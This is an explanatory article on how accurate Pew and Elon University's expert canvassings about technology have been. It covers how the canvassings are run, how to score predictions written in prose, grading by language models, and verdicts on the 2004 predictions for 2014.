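# How accurate expert essay canvassings have been about the future of technology

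## What an expert canvassing is and how one is run

An expert canvassing is a study in which researchers invite people they regard as knowledgeable to answer questions about the future, then publish the answers as percentages, themes and quotations. Those who reply are volunteers, so the results cannot represent a whole profession. Pew Research Center and Elon University began a series of canvassings on the internet and digital technology in 2004, and Elon has run it alone since late 2023. Many of the questions are about the world roughly ten years ahead, and the dates named in the early rounds have now passed.

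Most readers encounter a canvassing through a headline such as "most experts expect X by 2035" and want to know how much weight it deserves. In *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, for example, Anderson and Rainie (2026) report that 82% of their respondents expect artificial intelligence (AI) to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key societal systems within ten years or less. The figure comes from 386 people, out of more than 4,000 whom Elon University had invited. Readers need to know who these people are and what they voted on before asking whether such predictions tend to come true.

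### From the telephone to the internet

The series grew out of a 1983 book, *Forecasting the Telephone: A Retrospective Technology Assessment*, by Ithiel de Sola Pool, a communications researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Pool and his students read official documents, technical publications, speeches and marketing literature from the telephone's early decades to find out how people had expected it to change American life. They collected 186 predictions spanning 65 years. People had expected the telephone to help grassroots organisers, let workers move out of the cities, foster world peace, aid criminals and cause a decline in the art of writing, according to an excerpt from a book by Janna Quitney Anderson posted online by Elon University. Anderson, who teaches at Elon, thought the list nearly matched what people later predicted for the internet.

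Pool judged some of the telephone forecasts good and others bad, and concluded that the best came from people who considered the market and the technology together. Pool was also cautious about these judgments. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* quotes Pool's remark that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction", meaning that it is hard to establish what a technology changed, even afterward.

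In mid-2001 Lee Rainie, who then directed Pew's internet research, proposed that Elon repeat the exercise for the internet. Book and Frontani made a first attempt with a group of students and reported it in *Forecasting the Internet* (2002). They gathered 244 predictions made from 1993 to 1995, mostly from *The New York Times*, *Wired* and other newspapers and magazines, and sorted them into Pool's four categories: how people would use the technology, a use and the social change it would cause, a social change alone, and everything else. The first category included a forecast by Nicholas Negroponte of MIT that software agents would assemble a personal electronic newspaper for each reader. Book and Frontani did not mark any prediction right or wrong, because the wording of most of them made measurement impossible.

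Anderson widened the search in the spring of 2003. Her research class went through government documents, newsletters, conference proceedings and the business press from 1990 to 1995, the years in which the World Wide Web and the first browsers appeared. Their database holds more than 4,000 predictions by about 1,000 people. Many of those people were still active, so in September 2004 Pew emailed them and others a 24-question survey asking what they expected now. By 1 November, 1,286 people had answered. Unlike Pool, who had collected predictions long after the event, Pew and Elon were asking for new ones, with dates attached, that could be checked later.

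Further rounds followed every two years until 2014, and once or twice a year from 2016, according to Elon University's *Future of Digital Life Canvassings*. Rainie moved to Elon in 2023 to lead its renamed Imagining the Digital Future Center. The centre counts 52 reports in the series, but there were fewer separate groups of respondents because a single round often produced several reports, including eight from the 2014 round.

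### Who receives an invitation and who answers

For the first round, Pew sent just under 1,000 emails, starting with as many as possible of 200 prominent figures from the predictions database. *The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005) prints the invitation, which encouraged recipients to pass it on to friends and colleagues whose views interested them. Recipients forwarded it widely. About 7% of the addresses were dead, so at most some 930 invitations arrived, but 1,286 people completed the survey. At least 350 respondents, more than a quarter, must have come by another route, and the true number is surely higher because not everyone who received an email will have replied. The form also had a code for visitors who had received neither a direct nor a forwarded invitation.

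Fox and colleagues report a completion rate of 68%, meaning that 68% of visits to the survey page ended in a completed form. A form counted as complete once the respondent had got through question 6. The share of internet experts who replied can't be calculated, because nobody has a list of internet experts. For the same reason, the organisers computed no margin of error and warned readers against projecting the results onto any wider population. About half of the respondents had been online before 1993. Roughly a third worked in academic institutions and another third for companies or consulting firms.

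The 2007–08 round defined "expert" broadly. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet III* divided its 1,196 respondents into 578 experts and 618 other stakeholders. Some of the experts were past predictors from the 1990–95 database. The organisers hand-picked others for their positions, or reached them through the leadership mailing lists of bodies such as the Internet Society, the Association for Computing Machinery and ICANN, which oversees the internet's domain names. This round was also the first to send some invitations through Facebook. Most of the other stakeholders were included because they subscribed to the Pew project's email list or were otherwise known to its staff.

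So respondents were grouped by how they reached the form, and no one tested what they knew. Those quoted in that round include an ICANN board member, a sociologist of online communities, the executive editor of *Fortune*, a technology reporter from Vancouver and a consultant on virtual worlds. Few of them could have had professional knowledge of every topic, which ranged from copyright law to social tolerance to network engineering. The organisers found it striking that the 618 spread their votes much as the 578 did. People "in the trenches" may know as much as famous ones, or votes on such broad matters may draw more on general opinion than on special knowledge. Book and Frontani give some support to the second reading by mentioning a test in which high school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to anticipate whether a technology would succeed.

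Fox and colleagues noticed that many respondents were enthusiastic about advances in their own fields and sceptical about advances elsewhere. If that holds generally, the share of respondents who accept a prediction depends partly on how many of them work in the relevant field.

The rounds have also shrunk, at least by the figures Elon and Pew have published for a selection of them.

| Round | Subject | Date or period in question | People who answered |
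|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 14 statements about the internet's effects | 2014 | 1,286 |
| 2007–08 | Mobile devices, copyright, tolerance, privacy and other topics | 2020 | 1,196 (578 experts) |
| 2014 | Digital life | 2025 | more than 1,600 |
| 2017 | Whether trusted methods will block false narratives online | next ten years | 1,116 |
| 2018 | Whether AI will leave people better off | 2030 | 979 |
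| 2022 | The metaverse | 2040 | more than 600 |
| 2025–26 | Human resilience as AI spreads | set by the respondent's own estimate | 386 |

In the latest round, fewer than one in ten of the people invited answered any questions, and 251 wrote an answer to the open question. The views of the people who didn't respond are unknown, but people with strong feelings about a topic are probably more willing to take the time to write about it, so a low response rate would skew the results towards people who are alarmed or excited.

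Such a study is called a "canvassing" because it collects opinions from people who opt in, whereas a poll selects people at random so that the pollster can estimate what a larger population thinks. Anderson and Rainie call theirs "non-scientific" in the methods note. Even they don't use the term strictly, since their executive summary, on the next page, refers to "a 2026 survey," and journalists have little reason to be more careful.

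### How the organisers write the questions

In the early rounds, respondents could accept or reject scenario statements, each a sentence or short paragraph about the future. The organisers took topics from their own research, recent news and the predictions database. One statement from 2004 predicted that in 2014 the vast majority of internet users would still find it easy to copy and distribute digital products through anonymous peer-to-peer networks. A background page by Elon University pairs this statement with a 1994 article in which Kevin Kelly, then an editor of *Wired*, wrote that every effort to restrict copying was doomed.

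The organisers wrote these statements "to inspire reactions", not as their own forecasts, according to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*. They aimed for roughly equal numbers of good, bad and neutral outcomes, and deliberately packed several claims into one statement to start an argument. One example reads in part, "By 2014 use of the internet will increase the size of people's social networks", and goes on to claim that this will enhance trust in society. Many respondents accepted the first half and disputed the second, but they could cast only one vote on the whole statement.

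Respondents in 2004 could agree with a statement, disagree with it, or challenge its thrust or wording. The statement about social networks and trust drew by far the most challenges. Of the respondents, 39% agreed with it, 20% disagreed, 27% challenged it and 15% gave no response. (The figures exceed 100% because of rounding.) After each vote, respondents could write an answer in a box and either sign it or leave it anonymous.

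Later rounds relied more on broad questions, such as whether people will be better off by 2030 as AI spreads. These invite longer essays and avoid double-barrelled statements, but two people can both answer "better off" while imagining quite different futures.

### Votes and written answers

One of a canvassing's two outputs is the agreement share, the percentage of respondents who accept a statement. In 2004, 66% agreed that at least one devastating attack would hit the networked information infrastructure or the country's power grid within ten years. This does not mean that the experts saw a 66% chance of an attack. If every respondent had thought an attack 55% likely, all of them might have agreed, for a share of 100%. If two-thirds had felt certain of an attack and one-third certain there would be none, the share would have been about 66%. Respondents were not asked how sure they were,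 so the share cannot distinguish mild, widespread belief from strong belief in part of the group.

The percentages also depend on whether people who skipped a question are counted in the total, as they were in Pew's figures. For the attack prediction, 16% skipped the question, and about 79% of those who responded agreed. Excluding people who skipped also raises agreement from 32% to 39% for the prediction that by 2014 networks would be secure, most American votes would be cast online, and turnout would be higher. Percentages from different rounds can't be safely compared unless they use the same base.

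The organisers value the written answers more than the votes, and in 2004 called them the most interesting product of the survey. An answer can explain what a prediction depends on. When 52% agreed that 90% of Americans would have fast home connections by 2014, one respondent pointed out that 90% would first have to be online at all, and doubted that current trends would get them there. Others thought the figure could be reached only with government subsidy or a programme like the interstate highways. A vote alone gives readers no such reasoning to check against later events. Fox and colleagues also remarked that many who foresaw fast connections cited "more hopes than facts", which the votes alone would not have shown.

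Staff read the submissions, group them into themes, write a heading for each theme and pick quotations. For the 2007–08 report, they chose a sample from thousands of comments. Headings tend to make stronger claims than the responses under them. One heading in that report says that the division between personal and professional time will disappear, but 56% of respondents had agreed with a milder statement, that few lines would divide the two, "and that's OK". For the 2026 report, Anderson and Rainie used large language models to help find broad themes and organise the report. They also asked respondents whether they had used such models when writing their responses. Of the 197 essay writers who answered, 74% had used none, 19% had used one somewhat, and 7% said that it had made a significant difference to their response.

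Reports seldom count how many experts raised each theme, so "many experts" may mean forty people or two hundred. Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* (2026), the announcement of the latest report, has a headline saying that experts "call for radical change across institutions and social structures". According to its text, the "vast majority" of respondents called for leaders to build a coordinated resilience infrastructure. The executive summary gives percentages for when AI's role will grow, how many decisions it will guide, and how resilient and satisfied people will be, but not for the call to action. The 82% in the same paragraph is from the question about timing, and a quick reader could easily think it refers to the demand for radical change.

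### What the organisers want from a canvassing

Prediction is only part of the purpose. According to the 2004 welcome page, the goal was to see where experts agreed and disagreed about the internet's social impact, in the hope of informing policy makers, provoking debate among scholars and prompting engineers to think about the effects of what they build. Anderson has argued that people who foresee a technology's consequences often do so to help their society prepare and make better choices. The 2004 form ended with a question about respondents' dream applications. Much of the 2026 executive summary consists of recommendations, including independent safety audits before an AI system is released and areas of work reserved for humans.

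Hopes, warnings and advice need to be read differently from forecasts. Someone who writes that AI will destroy solitude may be estimating how likely that is, or may be urging readers to protect solitude while they can. If readers do protect it, the warning has worked even though the forecast was wrong. Fox and colleagues saw a conflict in the 2004 answers between what respondents hoped the internet would do and what they thought achievable in ten years. The form did not ask respondents to separate the two.

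Other ways of asking experts about the future are more structured. In a Delphi panel, a group answers anonymously over several rounds and sees a summary of its answers between rounds. In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities on questions with fixed rules for deciding the outcome, and receive scores. Superforecasters are people whose past tournament scores placed them among the most accurate participants. By contrast, respondents to a Pew or Elon canvassing answer once, without seeing what the others wrote, and nobody scores their answers.

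## How to score a prediction made in prose

To check whether the experts in a canvassing were right, a reader has to supply the scoring rules afterwards. The scorer first extracts the claims from the text and splits compound ones. The scorer then fixes the date, chooses a measure and a threshold, chooses the source to check the outcome against, and decides between all-or-nothing and partial credit. Finally, several graders score the claims, and the scorer compares the result with a baseline, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues" that a forecast must beat to be useful.

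The scorer should settle these rules before looking up what happened. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, which is called hindsight bias, and they may read a loose sentence as if its author had meant what happened. Scorers can't forget the news they have already seen, but they can at least write down the threshold before looking up the figure. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades a 2024 essay on AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, also lists the conditions under which the scorer would change a grade.

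### Turning sentences into claims

The scorer first has to pick out the sentences that could turn out wrong. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, did this for five sets of writings from the 1990s about warfare in 2020. They dropped statements too vague to assess, such as "growing role of information". They also removed qualifiers, so a prediction that a technology was possible if research went well became a prediction that it would exist by 2020. This left 81 short statements in a common form.

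Removing the qualifiers treats a cautious author like a reckless one. Dropping vague statements lets authors avoid a miss by being vague, and can make a muddled forecaster look accurate on the few statements that remain. Scorers can limit this problem by publishing how many statements they discarded. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, outside graders marked slightly more than 10% of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions "impossible to decide". Luu's *Futurist predictions* gives the trend forecaster John Naisbitt no percentage at all because his predictions were too vague. Even when the discards are published, a tally will favour numerical claims, which are the easiest to grade, over strategic ones that may matter more.

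Many of the surviving sentences will contain more than one claim. The 2004 statement on online voting contains three: that by 2014 network security would no longer be a concern, that Americans would cast more than half their votes online, and that turnout would rise.

| Claim | Measure and threshold | Can a scorer decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Network security concerns solved | None given; "solved" could mean no breaches, or few enough to hold an election online | Only after supplying a threshold |
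| Most votes cast online | Online ballots as a share of all ballots; above 50% | Yes, from official counts |
| Higher turnout | Voters as a share of eligible people; above an earlier election | Yes, after choosing the earlier election |

The 35% of respondents who disagreed with the statement could have doubted any of the three claims. One anonymous respondent, quoted by Fox and colleagues, revised it to say that security concerns would persist, most Americans would vote online anyway, and turnout would stay the same. J. Scott Marcus of the Federal Communications Commission thought the word "solved" was too optimistic but expected turnout to rise.

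If the scorer treats the statement as a single prediction, it is true only if all three claims are true. A respondent who thought each claim 70% likely, and independent of the others, would put the chance of all three at about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and so should reject the statement despite thinking each claim likely. Americans cast only a tiny share of their ballots online in 2014, which makes the whole statement false whatever happened to security and turnout. Splitting the statement shows which claim failed, but it lets a forecaster collect easy hits from the trivial parts of a bold prediction, and a statement with three claims counts three times in the total unless the scorer gives each original statement equal weight. Splitting also drops the organisers' words "resulting in", which made online voting the cause of higher turnout, so the turnout claim would count as a hit even if turnout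 rose for some other reason.

The date can also be ambiguous, since "by 2014" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. On the first reading, the election to check for the turnout claim is the presidential election of 2012, and on the second it is the midterms of November 2014. Midterms draw fewer voters, so comparing 2014 with 2004, a presidential year, would show a fall that has nothing to do with the internet. The fair comparison is with 2002, the last midterm before the canvassing.

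Scorers also differ over near misses. *2025 in AI predictions* gives the verdict "False, but close" to a forecast that a model matching OpenAI's o3 would run in a certain amount of memory by the third quarter of 2025. Such a model arrived in the fourth quarter. Kott and Perconti describe an earlier study in which a forecast counted as correct if the event fell within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date, which gives a ten-year forecast a window of six years. A wide window suits readers who care more about whether something is coming than about when, but a very wide one makes it hard for a forecast to fail. If moving the deadline by a few months reverses many verdicts, the scorer should publish the results for both dates.

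Choosing a measure and a threshold is harder when the key word is an adjective. The 2004 statement, for example, predicted a "devastating" attack on the information infrastructure or the power grid within ten years. Simson Garfinkel, a computer security writer, replied that such attacks already happened every 6 to 12 months, unless "devastating" meant loss of life. Fred Hapgood, a science writer, disagreed with the prediction if the word meant something like 24 hours without the internet. Another respondent said yes if it meant very costly, and no if it meant widespread suffering or death. The organisers never defined the word, so a scorer could call the statement already true in 2004 or false ten years later, depending on the definition used.

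The opposite mistake is to set a threshold that is certain to be met. One 2004 statement predicted "increasing numbers of arrests" based on surveillance through networked devices, and a respondent pointed out that a growing population makes more arrests inevitable. Arrests per person would be a better measure. The respondent added that much government surveillance is secret, so the figures might not exist.

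Before relying on a measure, a scorer should name the source that will decide the answer. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025, each with a fixed rule for deciding the answer. A human forecaster checked 100 of them and found that three had no valid answer. A US government shutdown had stopped the data for one, and the sources named for the other two did not publish the required figures. If this happens within three months, it will happen more often over ten years, as agencies close or change their definitions. Naming a single source stops a scorer from choosing a convenient figure later, but a long forecast also needs a fallback.

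### Verdicts, graders and baselines

All-or-nothing marking, which counts each prediction as right or wrong, is simple and leaves graders less room for leniency. It is also harsh on a forecast that got the substance right and one detail wrong, so Kott and Perconti let their graders give fractions between 0 and 1. The choice of method can change the result a great deal. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field that grades its own forecasts, counts 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses among the ten predictions it made in 2025. That is 20% correct if partial hits count for nothing and 45% if they count for half. Over all 69 predictions graded since 2018, the two methods give 48% and 57%. Readers who are given only one of these figures can't see how much the choice of method affected it.

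Several graders are better than one, because a single grader's verdicts can shift after a conversation. Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far*, graded 35 predictions from an essay on AI in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to another forecaster. How closely graders agree depends on the task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses from language models and agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs of raters. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners marked the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar examination and reached an agreement score of only 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Predictions in prose are probably more like the legal essays.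 When graders disagree, the scorer should report the split, since an average of 0.5 may mean that every grader judged the prediction half right, or that half judged it right and half judged it wrong.

Authors often grade their own forecasts. They know what they meant, but they can also reinterpret it to fit what happened. *Assessing Kurzweil* finds about 30% of Kurzweil's predictions true and calls him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Self-graders aren't always lenient, and the State of AI Report credited itself with two hits out of ten. Still, other people can't check a verdict that depends on what the author privately meant. Holden Karnofsky commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to score hundreds of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. His blog, Cold Takes, reports that Arb used outside contractors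 to do the scoring and then offered readers $5 for every entry they got corrected.

A hit rate means little without a baseline to compare it with. Among the 1,499 questions in the study by Bosse and colleagues, 71% resolved "no", so a forecaster who always answered "no" would have looked impressive. The State of AI Report makes the same point about AI, where predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well without being informative. The baseline has to suit the claim. The 2004 prediction that 90% of Americans would have fast home connections by 2014 should be compared with "the trend continues", because "no change" would be too easy to beat. Where no trend exists, graders can rate difficulty instead. Spicer used Arb's scale, which runs from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for a prediction made with no trend to go on, and multiplied it by a correctness score from 0 to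 2. This rewards boldness, but a wild claim that fails loses no more points than a dull one that fails. A grader who rates difficulty after the event may also be swayed by hindsight bias again.

### Why an agreement share is not a probability

The share of experts who agree with a prediction does not reflect how sure they are, so it can greatly exaggerate a difference in belief. If every expert's estimate of an event's likelihood rose from 40% to 60%, the share agreeing that it will happen could rise from 0% to 100%.

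Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, worked out the most that can be learned from yes-or-no answers. If people say "yes" when they think an event is more likely than not, then everyone who said "yes" holds a probability between 50% and 100%, and everyone who said "no" holds one between 0% and 50%. If a share s of the group says "yes", the group's average probability is at least s/2, when every "yes" stands for 50% and every "no" for 0%. It is at most (1 + s)/2, when every "yes" stands for 100% and every "no" for 50%. If 66% say "yes", for example, the average could be anything from 33% to 83%. The range is always 50 points wide, however large the group.

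Real answers can be less accurate than this best case. Manski examined a survey that asked young Americans in autumn 1973 what they expected to be doing the following October. In the best case, at least half of those who expected to be taking vocational courses would have been taking them a year later, but about 16% were. Respondents had either misjudged their chances or said "yes" to something they thought unlikely, and an expert asked about the whole of society could do either. Manski proposed asking people for a probability instead.

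### The Brier score and calibration

Once a forecaster has given a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The Brier score of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average. Lower is better, a perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Squaring makes confident mistakes count more, so if an event does not happen, a forecast of 60% scores 0.36 and a forecast of 90% scores 0.81. Forecasters also get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and 0.25 by saying 90%.

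The 2004 statement about a devastating attack shows the problem with using the share of respondents who agreed as the probability p. Of the respondents, 66% agreed, 11% disagreed, 7% challenged the statement and 16% gave no answer. The share who agreed depends on which of these groups the scorer counts, and the score depends on both that share and the verdict on whether the prediction came true.

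| Who counts | Agreement share | Score if false | Score if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (66 of 100) | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Everyone who responded (66 of 84) | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Only those who agreed or disagreed (66 of 77) | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.02 |

If the statement is judged false because "devastating" is read to mean mass suffering or a very long outage, the experts score worse than a constant forecast of 50% under all three ways of counting them. How much worse depends on who is counted. Counting everyone makes the group look better than it should, because it treats people who skipped the question as if they had doubted the attack. Leaving out everyone who challenged the statement discards some real doubters, because a few challenged it on the grounds that they expected no attack that serious. The middle row is the most defensible of the three. But the definition of "devastating"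 affects the score far more than the choice of whom to count, because the same votes score close to perfect on Garfinkel's looser reading.

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Judging skill takes many forecasts and a check of calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) allows such a check because it makes two forecasts in each of five areas of AI progress, one at about 80% and one at about 20%. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about four of the five at 80% should come true, and about one of the five at 20%. With so few forecasts, though, three or five hits in the 80% group would prove little. Nobody can run this check on the early canvassings, because their respondents gave no probabilities.

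A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without telling one question from another, so calibration alone isn't enough to show skill. Of the questions that Bosse and colleagues resolved "yes" or "no", 29% came out "yes". Someone who had said 29% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of their AI forecasters, scored 0.134. A score of 0.21 is a fairer baseline for its skill than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%.

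### Coverage

Defenders of canvassings can point out that at least one respondent often foresaw what happened, which neither hit rates nor Brier scores capture. Coverage is the share of eventually important developments that at least some respondents named in advance. It is fair to measure this, since a forecaster can avoid errors by saying very little. Kott and Perconti regard a failure to foresee a technology as just as serious as a false prediction, although they did not count such failures.

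But a large enough collection of essays will have high coverage just because of its size. Suppose each essay independently has a 1% chance of mentioning some development. With 251 essays, the number in the latest Elon round, the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.99²⁵¹, or about 92%. A reader who picked one essay at random would still have a 1% chance of finding a mention, and nothing would distinguish that essay from the other 250.

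The essays also contradict one another. Asked in 2004 whether people would still copy digital products freely in 2014, one respondent wrote, "We're headed towards digital prohibition." Another expected young people to share everything without hesitation. A third thought file-sharing networks would survive but most people wouldn't bother with them. On education, Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, wrote that the internet would replace schools, while another respondent thought online learning would need decades, if not centuries, to match the classroom's status. When answers vary this much, one of them is likely to look right ten years later, but readers in 2004 could not tell which.

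High coverage is useful to people who need a list of possibilities, such as planners deciding which emergencies to rehearse, but it is little help to someone who must bet on one of them. A scorer who reports coverage should list the important developments without consulting the essays, and say how many respondents named each one and how many predicted the opposite.

### Grading by language models

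The human check in the study by Bosse and colleagues averaged 13 minutes a question, even with AI assistance, so checking all 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours. Language models can do the reading for very little money. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, tried this on a large scale in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (2025). He collected the 30 front-page articles for each day of December 2015 from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, along with their comments. He asked GPT 5.1 Thinking to summarise each of the 930 threads, say what had happened since, pick the most prescient and most wrong comments, and give individual commenters letter grades. The run took around an hour and cost about $58. Karpathy then ranked commenters by their average grade.

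Karpathy found the first trial better and more detailed than his own manual grading, but he did not test the grades against those of other people. The procedure also skips most of the steps above. The model received no list of claims, no thresholds and no baseline, and it had to research the outcome and grade the comments in one pass, so nothing guarded against hindsight bias. The effect is visible in his published ranking, *Hall of Fame*. The top commenter earned one A+ for stressing a security technique that browsers went on to use, which is at least close to a forecast. Another A+ was for being "clear-eyed about Go's runtime complexity", which is a sound opinion about the programming language as it stood in 2015 rather than a forecast.

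Tests against human scorers show that models make errors both in extracting predictions and in grading them. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, gave models an article by Asimov from which Arb had extracted 14 predictions. The model matched 10 of the 14 and gave 7 of those the same score as Arb. Across runs on the same text, GPT-4o extracted 6 to 17 predictions, and the stronger o1 extracted 12 to 17. When Spicer later tried o3-mini on the AI essay, it merged separate claims into one. It also gave a passage about 2024 a deadline of 2030, then graded it as though 2030 had passed. On a scale from 0 to 2, its correctness scores differed from Spicer's by 0.75 on average. It did find two predictions that Spicer had missed. These were early models, and o3-mini had no web search.

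Models do much better when someone has already turned the prose into questions with fixed rules. Bosse and colleagues had three copies of Gemini 3 Pro decide each question using the web, and brought in Claude Opus 4.5 when the three disagreed. On the 100 questions that humans checked, the system made four errors, giving two wrong answers and answering two questions that had no valid answer. It declared only 5 of the 1,499 questions invalid, or 0.3%, compared with 3% in the human-checked sample. Many questions drawn from essay predictions have no valid answer, so this tendency to answer anyway would do more harm there.

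Studies from other fields fit the same pattern. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests AI on software design, a model applying fixed criteria agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time, about as often as two human reviewers agreed with each other (89.6%). *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In one of them, a model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time, so a scorer who reports high agreement should specify whether it is with any one expert or with the majority.

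Several models can agree on a grade even when human graders would dispute it. In the Thai bar study, 26 models marked the same 15 answers as three human examiners, one of whom read the marking rules differently from the other two. Most of the models scored in or near the range of the majority, and none reproduced the minority reading. Three leading models agreed with one another far more than the human examiners did (0.77 against 0.36) because they had converged on one side of a real dispute. A panel of models could agree just as closely on what "devastating" meant in 2004, so the scorer would not learn that the word was in doubt.

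## The 2004 predictions for 2014

None of the 14 statements that Pew and Elon put to 1,286 people in autumn 2004 had fully come true by the end of 2014. Six were false, four were partly true, and the other four had no main claim that could be judged true or false. At least half of the respondents had agreed with each of eight statements, three of which turned out false.

These verdicts depend on how strictly a scorer reads the wording. Here, a statement is true if all its main claims held, partly true if only some did, and false if none held and at least one failed. Background clauses such as "as telework and home-schooling expand" earn no credit, because respondents were voting on the consequences. Words the organisers left undefined have their ordinary meaning, so a "devastating" attack has to cause deaths or a long and widespread outage.

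### Home broadband and online voting

Two of the statements set thresholds that can be checked against official figures. Fifty-two percent of respondents agreed that 90% of Americans would go online from home in 2014, over networks dramatically faster than those of 2004. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *A Digital Nation*, 75.1% of households had high-speed internet that year. A survey by the research firm Leichtman, summarised in Lightwave's *Broadband in 79% of U.S. Homes, 95% of Internet Homes* (2014), found 79%, up from 20% in 2004. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026), which covers adults instead of households, shows that 70% subscribed to home broadband in September 2013 and 67% in July 2015. It has no figure for 2014.

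The prediction was wrong even if fast mobile connections used at home are counted, because only 84% of American adults used the internet at all in 2014. The share did not reach 90% until 2019. One respondent had correctly objected in 2004 that 90% of Americans would first have to be online. Home broadband adoption was 78% in 2026.

Growth stalled partly because of smartphones. Pew Research Center (2015) found that the small drop after 2013 coincided with a rise in the number of adults who had a smartphone but no broadband service at home. The prediction also said that connections would be "dramatically faster". Telecompetitor's *Akamai U.S. Average Peak Broadband Speed is Nearly 50 Mbps* gives an average speed of 11.1 megabits per second at the end of 2014 and an average peak of 49.4. Judging that part would mean choosing between the two measures, but the prediction failed either way because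 adoption fell short of 90%.

The prediction about online voting, which 32% accepted, was wrong about security, online ballots and turnout. In the 2014 midterms, ordinary ballots cast in person on election day made up 60.6% of the total, according to the federal Election Assistance Commission (EAC, 2015). Overseas and military voters, the main group that states allowed to return ballots electronically, cast 0.2%. Many states accepted their electronic ballots only by fax or email attachment, and Utah made them waive their right to a secret ballot, according to the Virginia Department of Elections' *Electronic Return Options Currently Permitted by 28 States and 1 U.S. Territory* (2014). Alaska was the only state that let any absentee voter return a ballot electronically, according to the OSET Institute's *Into the (Voting) Wild* (2014).

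Security was one reason that states were so cautious. NIST, the federal standards agency, concluded in 2011 that malware on voters' own computers could compromise the secrecy or integrity of their ballots, and that secure internet voting needed more research. By two measures, turnout in 2014 was lower than in the comparable midterms of 2002. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Reports Congressional Voting Turnout is at Lowest Mark Since 1978* (2015) gives a 2014 rate of 41.9%, based on asking people whether they voted. PBS's *2014 midterm election turnout lowest in 70 years* (2014) gives 36.4% of eligible voters, based on a projection from a research project that tracks turnout.

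### All 14 verdicts

The evidence on most other statements is weaker. For virtual classes, telework, copying and surveillance, the table relies largely on *Predictions Ten Years Later*, a post on POTs and PANs, the blog of the telecommunications consultancy CCG. The post grades nine of the 14 statements, mostly from professional knowledge and with few figures. Rows that name no source are based on general knowledge of the period and deserve less confidence than the rows on broadband and voting. The percentages agreeing come from Fox and colleagues, and the denominator includes people who skipped the question.

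| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Evidence as of 2014 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A devastating attack hits the information network or power grid | 66% | No crippling attack (POTs and PANs) | False |
| Networked devices allow more surveillance, and arrests based on it increase | 59% | Surveillance grew (POTs and PANs); nobody counted the arrests | Partly true |
| Most students spend part of the school day in virtual classes | 57% | Rare in schools, routine in many advanced degrees (POTs and PANs) | False |
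| Work and leisure blur, sharply altering family life | 56% | Telework and home-schooling grew (POTs and PANs); no measure of the blurring | Cannot be decided |
| An age of creativity begins, and independent works win wide attention | 54% | Amateur video and blogs drew huge audiences; no measure of an "age of creativity" | Partly true |
| All media stream into the home, and computers replace the television as its centrepiece | 53% | All kinds of media were available online; 18–34s spent more time online at home than watching TV (Lightwave), but television stayed central in most homes | Partly true |
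| 90% of Americans have much faster home connections | 52% | 75.1% of households had high-speed internet (U.S. Census Bureau) | False |
| The vast majority can still easily copy digital products through anonymous peer-to-peer networks | 50% | Record companies shut down sites, and legal streaming grew (POTs and PANs); no measure of who could still copy | Cannot be decided |
| Groups of zealots solidify and grow | 48% | No agreed count of zealots or their groups | Cannot be decided |
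| Civic involvement and group membership increase substantially | 42% | Midterm turnout fell to 41.9% (U.S. Census Bureau); union and church membership declined | False |
| Online medical resources substantially improve health care's main problems | 39% | Health spending took a larger share of the economy than in 2004 | False |
| Social networks grow far larger, and this enhances trust | 39% | Online networks grew; trust in other people did not | Partly true |
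| Most people filter out opposing views online, which deepens polarisation | 32% | Polarisation grew; researchers disagree about the filtering | Cannot be decided |
| Security is solved, most votes go online and turnout rises | 32% | Overseas and military ballots were 0.2% of the total (EAC); turnout fell | False |

A larger share of respondents agreed with the statement about a devastating attack than with any other. It was judged false, but that verdict is more open to dispute than the other false verdicts, because the statement would be true on Garfinkel's looser reading. The organisers asked about cyberattacks again a decade later.

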